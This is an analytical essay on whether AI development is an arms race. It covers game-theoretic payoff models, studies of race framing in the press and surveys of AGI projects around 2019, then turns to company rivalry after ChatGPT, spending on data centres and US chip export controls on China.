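They deny that any rival is certain to race, and do not say what a country should do if one were. They also argue that a country that races helps persuade others that they must. Amodei's January essay took the opposite view of China, arguing that nobody has a way to enforce an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* likewise calls a verified slowdown "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". The disagreement is partly about how bad each outcome would be, and partly about whether governments can build enough trust to avoid the worst ones.

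### Whether a lead buys safety

A lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. A company that pauses loses revenue and can only guess how close its competitors are. OpenAI had few equals in 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control superhuman AI and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. A lead and a public commitment were not enough in this case, though one case cannot show that leaders always behave this way.

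Rivals can also shorten the lead. A competitor that is 12 months behind will reach the leader's current position in eight months if it works 50 percent faster than the leader did, and sooner if it steals the model. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States for this reason, limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run the models they steal.

How the leader got ahead matters too. Suppose two countries would each reach a dangerous level of AI in ten years at an unhurried pace. One doubles its speed and gets there in five years, and the other follows a year later. Even if the leader spends that whole year on safety, it has had six years to prepare instead of ten. A lead gained by slowing the rival doesn't shorten the leader's time to prepare, so Amodei's proposal for chip controls is stronger than a simple call to go faster.

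The results so far are mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes a policy paper that Anthropic published in May 2026. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would have only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese laboratories were nonetheless close to the frontier. Anthropic blames this partly on smuggled chips and on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. If that is right, stricter enforcement might widen the gap, but it would help much less if the main cause is that ideas spread quickly. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its beliefs about China.

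Even a secure national lead might not be used to slow down, because several companies share it. If OpenAI and Anthropic were two years ahead of Chinese laboratories but only weeks apart from each other, neither could pause without falling behind the other. Amodei's solution is a common legal framework for companies in democracies, but he wrote in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest rules. By September he was calling on companies to slow down anyway. Anthropic had already acknowledged, in a report covered in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*, that although a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped.

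## The view that there is no race, or that calling it one creates it

Amodei and his critics disagree about whether to race, but both assume that rivals are racing or soon will be. That assumption was already conventional in June 2019, when Rogers wrote in *Have Strategists Drunk the "AI Race" Kool-Aid?* that a US-Chinese race for dominance in AI had become "something of an axiom" among officials and analysts.

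Some who reject the axiom say that "arms race" is a false description, and others say that the phrase makes rivals hurry. The two objections are independent. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, grants that many people are hurrying to build AI but questions whether hurrying serves even their own interests.

### AI is not a weapon

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked four experts about the global AI competition for its May/June 2019 issue. The editor, Mecklin, wrote in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* that the usual comparison with the nuclear arms race is misleading, because AI is many technologies and most of their uses are probably not military. One of the four, Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge, argued that competition across "all sectors of multiple economies" is "not really an arms race". She feared that describing it in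 military terms would lead governments to adopt policies that made war more likely. Another, Chris Demchak, also rejected the phrase "arms race" but thought China's rise could profoundly disrupt the global order.

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. But the history he recounts shows that falling behind in a general-purpose technology can be ruinous. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output, and Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900, after industrialising, Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. This shift took a century, though, so spending an extra year testing steam engines would hardly have changed a country's position.

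Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet most of Wallace's conditions for an arms race, since they are roughly comparable in strength and shape their defence policies around each other, but they fail the condition on spending. Scharre's evidence was that AI made up a tiny share of the US defence budget. Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows, but the conclusion still holds. For AI alone to raise the growth of a budget of about $700 billion from 5 percent to 10 percent, the Pentagon would have had to spend another $35 billion on AI within a year, bringing its total AI spending to eight times the previous level.

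The share was still small five years later. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Scharre put it at barely 1 percent and said the contest was over which armed forces could adopt AI faster. But Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, says that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating worldwide and that commercial AI companies are increasingly embedded in national defence. This weakens Scharre's evidence but doesn't overturn it, because some of the money comes from an investment boom that would have happened without military rivalry.

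A test based on military budgets also cannot detect a race among companies. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US-Chinese race for global dominance largely "a fiction" but says that a race to AGI does exist, mostly among American companies.

### The danger of unsafe systems

In Foreign Affairs' *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre argued that the real danger to a country was that the perception of a race would "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", not that the country would fall behind. He imagined a government with an AI system that could break into enemy networks. Worried that an adversary was building something similar, the government might cut testing short and use the system early. This could happen even if the adversary's project was far from complete or didn't exist.

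His best-documented example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under "schedule pressures", the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called vortex ring state. The same hazard later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19. This is good evidence that hurry leads people to skip tests and that skipping them can cause deaths, but weaker evidence about races, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor.

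Armed forces also have reasons to be careful, since commanders want weapons that work and that they can control. They are also not known for adopting technology quickly. Scharre answers that an organisation can be slow overall and still be reckless at one stage. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet production began before the first test flight.

Scharre also worries about the speed of war. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its enemies may feel they have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Stock markets have had a similar problem with automated trading, and regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too sharply, but no regulator can do this for countries at war. Scharre calls this a security dilemma, meaning that the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less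 safe. He even accepts the term "arms race" in the biologist's sense, for predators and prey that evolve to outrun each other. He expects several of the same harms as people who talk of an AI arms race, so his disagreement with them is partly about the term.

He was also writing about existing, unreliable AI, and told readers there was "no need to fear a robot uprising". After most of the accidents he describes, people could repair the system and try again, so his argument for caution doesn't depend on a dangerous threshold.

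### How a false belief could start a race

Scharre urged officials to tone down their talk of an arms race because it could become self-fulfilling. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised the same concern in February 2018 in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which also assessed risks such as corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since laboratories were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals. To encourage collaboration, they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI.

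A false belief could start a race. For example, one country might wrongly think that another is a year away from a powerful new system, when it is really five years away, and respond by dropping some of its tests and spending heavily on its own project. Officials in the other country might see the spending, conclude that the first country is close to a breakthrough, and start an emergency programme. The first country's spies would then report that programme as proof that the original fear was right. The two countries would now be in a real race, even though each had reacted sensibly to what it saw.

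The United States built the atomic bomb partly because scientists urged it to, fearing that Germany would get there first, but Germany never came close. In the *Bulletin* article *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, Haydn Belfield and a co-author draw on nuclear history to warn against "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a military build-up poorly matched to a state's actual security situation. Some fears of a rival do prove correct, as American fears of a Soviet bomb did in 1949, so their advice amounts to checking claims about rivals carefully rather than assuming they are false.

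On this view, American talk of a race could turn China into the competitor it describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that people promote the stronger versions of the race story almost exclusively in the West, and that many of them stand to benefit from investment or looser regulation. Their interests don't show that they are wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

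Talk of a race can also do harm without speeding anyone up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a study mainly of the United States, argues that since 2022 politicians and company leaders have increasingly used the idea of an arms race to resist regulation at home and keep international agreements vague. Companies facing weaker rules as a result may take more risks even if they work no faster.

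### How common race talk was

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) measured how often journalists and the people they quoted described AI as a race. Their first study, *Mainframes* (2020), covered more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019. The researchers searched for any description of AI as a contest between companies or governments, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They sorted each use by whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate people to change something, or criticise the description itself.

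Most uses of the race description were explanatory, but a growing share aimed to motivate or criticise. In the United States, the people who most often used it to motivate others came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. This is the most relevant finding for the causal objection because it shows that influential people used race talk to press for action, though it doesn't show that anyone acted differently as a result.

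In a larger study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They counted the competition frame when "AI" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race", and compared it with three other ways of describing AI.

| Description of AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
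|---|---|---|
| A competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| A source of mass unemployment | 688 | 0.5% |
| An economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but more than 95 percent of articles about AI used none of them. Many of those articles were financial news. The competition frame's share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, fell, and then levelled out. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that hardening opinion among foreign-policy specialists before 2015 may have spread to the general press, though their counts cannot establish this.

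The method also counts very different kinds of competition together. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or about 30 percent, and a company announcing that it leads its competitors in AI is not calling for an arms race. But a search for set phrases also misses writers who describe a race in other words. The figures stop in 2020, before ChatGPT, so they do not show how common race talk has since become.

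Opponents of a race have spread the phrase too. In 2015, the year of the peak, AI researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, saying the key question was whether to start or prevent "a global AI arms race".

### Whether hurrying pays

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asks what a purely selfish player should do, whatever people call the competition. She begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs 1, and a player who has more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, worth 10. She then imagines that building AI is certain to destroy everything both players own, and finally that there is a 50% chance of this.

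| What the players do | Ordinary arms race | Certain disaster if anyone builds | Even chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one builds | 9 for the builder, −10 for the other | −11 and −10 | −1 and −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |

With an even chance of disaster, a player who builds alone loses 1 by building, then loses 10 if disaster occurs or gains 10 if it doesn't, for an average result of −1. The player who does not build loses 10, either to the disaster or to the rival. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, so each loses 1 by building and an average of 5 to the disaster.

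The ordinary arms race, like the hockey game, is a prisoner's dilemma. If disaster is certain, each player does better not to build, whatever the other does. If the chance of disaster is even, each player does best to copy the other, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

The same calculation works for any chance of disaster. If the other player holds back, building is the better choice only when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, building is better until the chance reaches 90 percent. Grace reported in TIME in 2023 that nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Because 10 percent is well below 45 percent, the risk that many worried experts see is still consistent with an ordinary arms race.

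But Grace made up her numbers to illustrate the point, and in them extinction is no worse for a player than being beaten. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, varies how bad disaster is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. A reader replied that some people may see winning as being as good as disaster is bad, for instance because they expect AI to save them from dying of old age. For them the chance would have to be above 50 percent.

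In Grace's game, if a rival is certain to build, that decision alone creates the danger, so a player who holds back faces the same chance of disaster and also loses if the rival's AI works. Making the disaster worse therefore does not change what the player should do. Holding back can be the better choice at lower levels of risk if a second builder adds to the danger, either because both builders hurry more or because the loser's AI could also escape control.

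Hunter Ash, a defender of racing whom the post quotes, argues that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that built it in secret and kept control of it would win at once, and the loser could not retaliate. The post replies that mutual restraint can still be a stable outcome despite the fear of losing, if disaster is likely and bad enough, though that fear makes each side want more assurance about the other.

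Grace also tried a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. In one example, AGI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of a player's safety work also protects the rival's system. The player's best choice is still to give up any chance of winning and work only on safety, because it is better off losing to a fairly safe rival than winning with an unsafe system. The result depends on the rival using the research, which a company in a hurry might not do. Grace warns that the models are probably not very good, and concludes only that it isn't obvious whether to speed up or slow down.

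In her *TIME* essay she points out that researchers and investors may gain fame or fortune from winning even if the public gains little. Hurrying might therefore benefit the people who decide and still be too risky for the country or the world, so talk of what "we" must do to win can hide a conflict of interest.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, April 2026) compares the situation to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities haul in their horses is not a good reason for a city to haul in its own without looking inside. The comparison separates how people behave from what would benefit them, but it leaves out the harm to bystanders. A Trojan horse full of soldiers threatens mainly the city that lets it in, while an AI that nobody could control would also threaten the cities that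 had refused one. Grace's 2023 comparison, of a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, is closer to her payoffs. One person thinks of sprinting because Bob might sprint less carefully, but if the ice breaks, everyone falls in.

### Racers by belief

The usual reply to Grace is that the supposed racers say they are racing, they are going fast, and if one side stops, the other will get there first. She calls this "a fair response". She answers that champions can play chess as hard as they like at an event that gives prizes only for checkers, but they will be using the wrong strategy. People cite the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination, and she argues that both arguments work only if the incentives are those of a race.

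Her own payoffs show why the reply still matters. With an even chance of disaster, a player should hold back only if the other is more than 80 percent likely to do the same. Suppose a government puts that likelihood at 90 percent, and a year of speeches about an arms race lowers its estimate to 70 percent. It should now build, even though its rival has done nothing new and the technology is as dangerous as before. A mistaken belief is therefore enough to make racing the sensible choice, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. A government also cannot safely ignore a rival that is racing because of such a belief.

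American officials have often behaved as if they were in a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who found that President Biden's senior officials privately judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. According to the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, which studies peace, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy in January 2026 to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". The strategy concerned military AI in general, not AGI, but a Chinese planner might not trust that distinction. An official who learned that the competition fails Wallace's test would have little reason to slow down, but would have a reason if there were good evidence that the other side was holding back.

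## Who was trying to build AGI in 2019

Good evidence about rivals' AGI projects was scarce in 2019, but Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had begun to collect some. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), he looked for every project in the world that was trying to build AGI and counted 45. In 2020, he repeated the search with Fitzgerald and another co-author. They treated a project as active in 2020 if it had shown any public sign of activity since the start of 2018, even if it had since closed, so their results also describe 2019.

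### How the surveys counted projects

Both surveys relied on published information. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum used 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference papers, two online lists and extensive web searches for the first. For the second, he and his co-authors added the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub and suggestions from readers. They searched mainly in English.

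The count rose from 45 projects in 30 countries to 72 projects in 37 countries, mostly because of better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues looked again at 2017 with the new methods, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, and 15 others had joined them. The table applies the 2020 definitions to all three counts, and a few projects appear under two kinds of institution.

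| Projects | 2017, first count | 2017, recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In companies with public shareholders | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| In universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| In government bodies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| With known military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| With dedicated work on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| With about 50 or more full-time staff | 4 | 4 | 4 |

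Between 2017 and 2020, the number of AGI projects rose at companies and fell at universities, apparently because several professors who led projects moved to other work or retired. The total hardly changed, which is some evidence against a rush to build AGI, but the number of projects is a poor guide to how hard people were trying. A laboratory that grew from 60 people to 600 would have stayed in the same size category. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not try to measure each project's ability to build AGI, which depends on talent, money and computing power that projects often do not report.

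The surveys also depend on what people said they were doing. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because deep learning projects would have far outnumbered everything else. They excluded Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, because it concentrated on narrow AI. They also looked for AGI projects at seven other large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found none. A company could therefore have been doing work that later proved essential to AGI without appearing on the list.

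Fitzgerald and colleagues found another 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it. They left these out of the 72 and suspected that some were using the term to attract attention.

Some projects were probably missing. Six of those active in 2017 became publicly visible only later, so Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that about six more were hidden in 2020. This method can account for a start-up that has not yet launched its website, but not for a secret programme that never announces itself.

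### Two large laboratories and many small ones

Of the 72 projects, 53 had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, and the smallest seem to have been one-person hobbies. Only four were large, and two of those, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic projects in Lausanne that tried to simulate brains. The European Commission gave the Human Brain Project large-scale support, partly in the hope that brain simulation would revive Europe's economy. The project was probably the closest thing to a large government-funded AGI programme, and its funding rules restricted it to civilian purposes.

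The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, but in 2019 it released the text generator GPT-2 and set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. Microsoft agreed the same year to invest $1 billion in OpenAI over several years, according to *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper by Levin and Maas.

The deal put a technology giant behind each of the two laboratories. Microsoft also had its own AGI project, which ranked just below the four largest in the survey, and Facebook, Uber, Baidu and Tencent each had a smaller one. Only three of the 72 projects stated profit as a goal, though 45 belonged to for-profit companies. The most common stated aim was to benefit humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded what projects said without judging whether it was true, and warned that more projects were probably motivated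 by profit than said so.

A shared wish to benefit humanity might make rivals less eager to beat one another, and the survey contains other signs of cooperation. DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on safety research. Marcus Hutter, who led an Australian AGI project, was on leave at DeepMind. Duettmann and colleagues list staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain among the participants in a 2018 meeting on how to avoid a race. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought such links suggested a community at least partly working towards common goals rather than competing. But companies often share safety research while competing fiercely for staff and customers. The projects added in the second survey also had fewer links to others, which weakens the impression of a single community.

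The survey's findings on safety are more worrying. Eighteen projects did dedicated work on AGI safety, 12 acknowledged the issue but did no such work, and four dismissed it. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public position for the remaining 38. Academic projects tended to treat AGI as an intellectual challenge and pay little attention to its dangers.

Still, the two laboratories best placed to build AGI were among those that took safety seriously, at least in public. Shulman and Armstrong had expected the most cavalier competitors to take the lead, but in 2020 many of the projects with no stated position on safety were far too small to do so. That could change if a small project found a shortcut, or if a large company that had ignored AGI decided to pursue it.

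### Little sign of a government programme

Thirty-two of the projects were in the United States and five in China. Of the Chinese projects, two were at the government-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, one was at Baidu, one was at Tencent, and one was on GitHub. Chinese institutions were partners in four more projects, and Americans took part in six of these nine. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this suggested "a relationship that is more cooperative than competitive", at least in AGI research.

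Nine projects had known military connections, most of which were research grants. Agencies such as DARPA, which funds advanced research for the US military, paid American academics for basic science. The main exceptions were Cyc and Soar. The Texas company behind Cyc had worked for US defence agencies on problems such as terrorism analysis, and a company that grew out of Soar, a University of Michigan project, advertised military uses of its work. Fitzgerald and colleagues judged those uses largely tactical, meaning they would improve existing forces a little without transforming war. The two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had collaborated with a military medical academy.

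At least nine projects had military connections. The survey could not establish whether another 61 did, but many of those probably had none, since they did no military work and were not at the kind of university that usually takes defence money.

Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred from the absence of large government projects that "no government is aggressively pursuing AGI for its strategic advantage". They added that a secret military programme was possible but that they could not have studied one. Duettmann and colleagues' report on the June 2019 meeting in San Francisco listed the likelihood of a Chinese AGI megaproject as a question for further research.

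### What governments said they wanted

Governments were competing over AI in general. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which it called "a new focus of international competition". China was to keep up with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

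The plan never uses the term AGI, though an American official could easily have read it as the announcement of a race. Most of it concerns applications, including courts, hospitals, self-driving ships, "smart fisheries" and military uses such as support for commanders. The passages closest to AGI call for research on brain-inspired computing and on machine learning with "strong generalization capabilities". Another passage sets the goal of learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but for people and machines working together.

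The plan's best-known figures were targets for the size of China's core AI industry, not research budgets. The State Council wanted the industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. China could meet those targets by selling enough products such as cameras and translation apps.

Vladimir Putin called AI "the future" in 2017 and spoke of "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". Fitzgerald and colleagues thought both his remarks and the Chinese plan were mainly about narrow AI. In October 2019, however, Putin approved a national strategy that names AGI. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), in CSET's translation, defines "strong" AI as AI that can think, adapt and solve varied problems as a person does. It describes creating such AI as "a complex scientific and technical problem" that might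 also have harmful consequences.

The Russian government's AI strategy mentioned AGI as one purpose of future research techniques. Its six primary objectives were more ordinary: research, software, data, hardware, trained staff and regulation. The decree required every federal budget from 2020 to 2030 to include funding for the strategy as a whole, not for AGI specifically. The strategy was largely about catching up, and in it the government warned that a few leading players were raising barriers against everyone else and that Russia could fall behind economically.

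Whether a government's strategy mentioned AGI was therefore a poor guide to what its researchers were doing. Russia's national strategy included AGI, but the country led only three projects in the survey, none of which was large or based in a government body. China's plan didn't use the term, yet two of its government institutes were working on brain-inspired AI that Fitzgerald and colleagues counted as AGI research.

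President Trump signed an executive order on 11 February 2019 launching the American AI Initiative, which NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) called "a concerted effort to promote and protect AI technology". The order's first directive was that federal agencies should give AI research priority in their annual budgets. The benefits listed in the plan included better healthcare, safer transport, personalised education and higher crop yields. The Pentagon published its own AI strategy on 12 February.

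Levin and Maas reviewed the American and Chinese positions in 2020 and concluded that both were "largely focused on below-human-level AI applications". They saw little sign that either country feared being surprised by the other's AGI in the foreseeable future. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, a series of AI events that President Obama's White House sponsored had avoided any association with AGI.

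### The runway argument

Levin and Maas did not find this calm reassuring. They argued that governments would have little reason to spend heavily on AGI while nobody knew how to build it, but that this could change quickly. They called the period after such a change a "runway", when scientists would have made the main theoretical discoveries and the remaining problems would be clear enough for a huge engineering project to solve in a few years.

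The argument depends on how easily people can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time, which Levin and Maas call its "surface area". In 1932 the US government could have spent 40 percent of national income on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the parts of the problem were. By 1942 physicists could list them, including how to enrich uranium and how to shape the explosives, so more money could speed up the work.

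Levin and Maas estimated the cost of a crash programme from two precedents. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4 percent of US national income, which would have been about $80 billion a year in 2020. At that rate, Microsoft's entire investment in OpenAI would have lasted less than five days. Big science projects without military urgency cost far less. The ITER fusion reactor, for example, was expected to average just under $2 billion a year, shared among several countries.

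They considered three possibilities. The runway might lie ahead, with basic discoveries still to make. It might already have begun without most people noticing, if developers needed only to make existing systems much larger and train them on more data. Or there might never be one, because a single unexpected idea would suddenly make AGI possible with existing equipment. They thought the first was the most likely, and their evidence was the behaviour of people who should have known:

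- Almost none of the leading laboratories and researchers had described a complete plan for building AGI.
- No AI laboratory had obtained even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development.
- There were no credible rumours that the United States or China had started a crash programme, and Levin and Maas expected that such a large effort in so open a field would have started some.

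The third point partly fills the gap in the surveys. A small secret programme could have escaped notice, but one that employed thousands of researchers would have been hard to hide. The first two points show only what experts and investors believed, and Levin and Maas accepted that both groups could be missing a runway that had already begun. Governments can also believe a runway has begun when it hasn't. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA spent about $100 million a year on a programme that Levin and Maas regard as an early attempt at AGI, long before anyone knew what AGI would require.

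If the route to AGI did become clear, each government might reason that its rival could sprint there too, and start at once for fear of being second. Levin and Maas expected this even among governments that had no wish to dominate anyone. The lack of state programmes in 2019 was therefore weak evidence of restraint, since a government that holds back because it thinks AGI is impossible for now may act differently when it changes its mind. Promises to cooperate were also weak evidence, because they were easy to make while AGI seemed remote. Duettmann and colleagues quote a 2018 letter in which President Xi wrote that China was "willing to join hands with other countries" on AI.

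Levin and Maas also assumed that a crash programme would be too expensive for private companies, so they focused mainly on governments. Yet one of the warning signs they proposed was a laboratory suddenly seeking and attracting far more money, since it might have found a way to use it. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft fits that description on a small scale, though Levin and Maas mention it only in a footnote. A company could also increase its spending step by step as each larger system sold better than the last, without any government deciding to start a crash programme.

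### How far away AGI seemed

Expectations about timing help explain why governments were not in a hurry. Levin and Maas cite surveys in which a large proportion of AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at many or all tasks within "four or five decades", or by about 2060 to 2070.

A lead of a few months is worth little if AGI is 40 years away. A politician would retire long before it arrived, and rivals would have decades to copy the leader's discoveries. Anyone who thought that larger versions of existing systems would be enough had reason to expect AGI much sooner and to value an early lead more. A typical forecast was therefore a good guide to what most officials would do, but a poor one for the most ambitious laboratory.

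### What kind of race existed

In 2019, states were in a perpetual race for researchers, markets and military advantage in AI as a whole. The public evidence does not support the stronger claim that the United States, China or Russia was racing to build AGI first.

The claim that companies were racing to build AGI was partly true. DeepMind and OpenAI were both openly trying to build it, and each had a wealthy backer. But a race also requires each side to speed up because it fears the other will be first, and a count of projects cannot show that. OpenAI's Charter expressed concern about a race in the late stage of AGI development, which many researchers in 2019 thought was decades away.

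## Whether companies and states came to race for AGI after 2019

Since 2019, company leaders have left little doubt that they are hurrying because of competition from one another. Governments also still treat AI as a contest, but they seldom name AGI as the goal, and much of what they do would make sense even if AGI were not the goal.

### How chatbots turned research into rivalry

Anthropic's founding in 2021 gave the field a third ambitious laboratory. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all still releasing leading models, and none had yet pulled far ahead of the others.

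OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's managers had declared a "code red", according to The New York Times. Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not offered it to the general public. In February 2023 Google unveiled its own chatbot, Bard. The next day, Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, and "the race starts today", announced its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

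In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. The 2020 survey of AGI projects had left out Google Brain, although it was one of the most important groups. Its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT.

Nadella was talking about web search, where companies always compete for customers. But the laboratories that wanted AGI were now selling the models they hoped to turn into it, so each new product was also a step in their research. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had done well, Altman declared a "code red" of his own and postponed advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT. Google and OpenAI had each changed their plans because of the other, and this evidence of a race was missing in 2019.

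Their leaders also expect AGI soon. TIME reported in August 2025 that Altman expected the first AGI during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Altman is aiming for AI that can build its own successor in 2028. Facebook, which had only a small AGI project in the 2020 survey, set up a superintelligence laboratory in 2025 under its new name, Meta.

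So far, though, AGI has looked more like a stage in a perpetual race than a finish line, because companies can replace the goal as soon as somebody claims to have reached it. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's GPT-6 Astra model had reached the threshold of AGI, according to *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), an article on self-improving AI from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. No rival conceded, and Huxiu's writer complains that within days the industry had moved on to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI.

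### What the companies spend

TIME compared the money that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were putting into data centres to a dozen Manhattan Projects a year. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, so a dozen would cost about $360 billion, or a little over 1 percent of US national income. Levin and Maas estimated in 2020 that a crash programme for AGI would take about 0.4 percent and that only governments could afford one, but companies have spent well over that share without a government programme.

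Not all of this money is for AGI. Companies also use the data centres to store photographs, place advertisements and answer customers' questions, and would have built some of them anyway. Sales now pay for part of the research. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Each model had sold well enough to justify building a larger one, so nobody had to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the outset.

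The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A company that kept its computing power fixed for a year would fall far behind competitors that kept pace with the market, even if its researchers were just as good.

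### American controls on chips

Computing power is also the part of AI that a government can most easily withhold, because very few companies make the best chips or the machines that produce them. The United States has used this advantage to limit China's access to computing power since 2022, though not consistently.

| Date | American decision | Chinese access to computing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment | Less |
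| October 2023 | It extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the first rules | Less |
| January–May 2025 | President Biden's officials issue a system of worldwide limits, and President Trump's withdraw it | Little change |
| April–August 2025 | Trump's officials block the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allow sales in return for a share of the revenue | Less, then more |
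| December 2025 | Trump approves licences for certain more advanced chips | More |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Less |

The November 2026 rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, addressed a gap in the earlier rules. Under those rules, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could still rent them abroad and use them over the internet.

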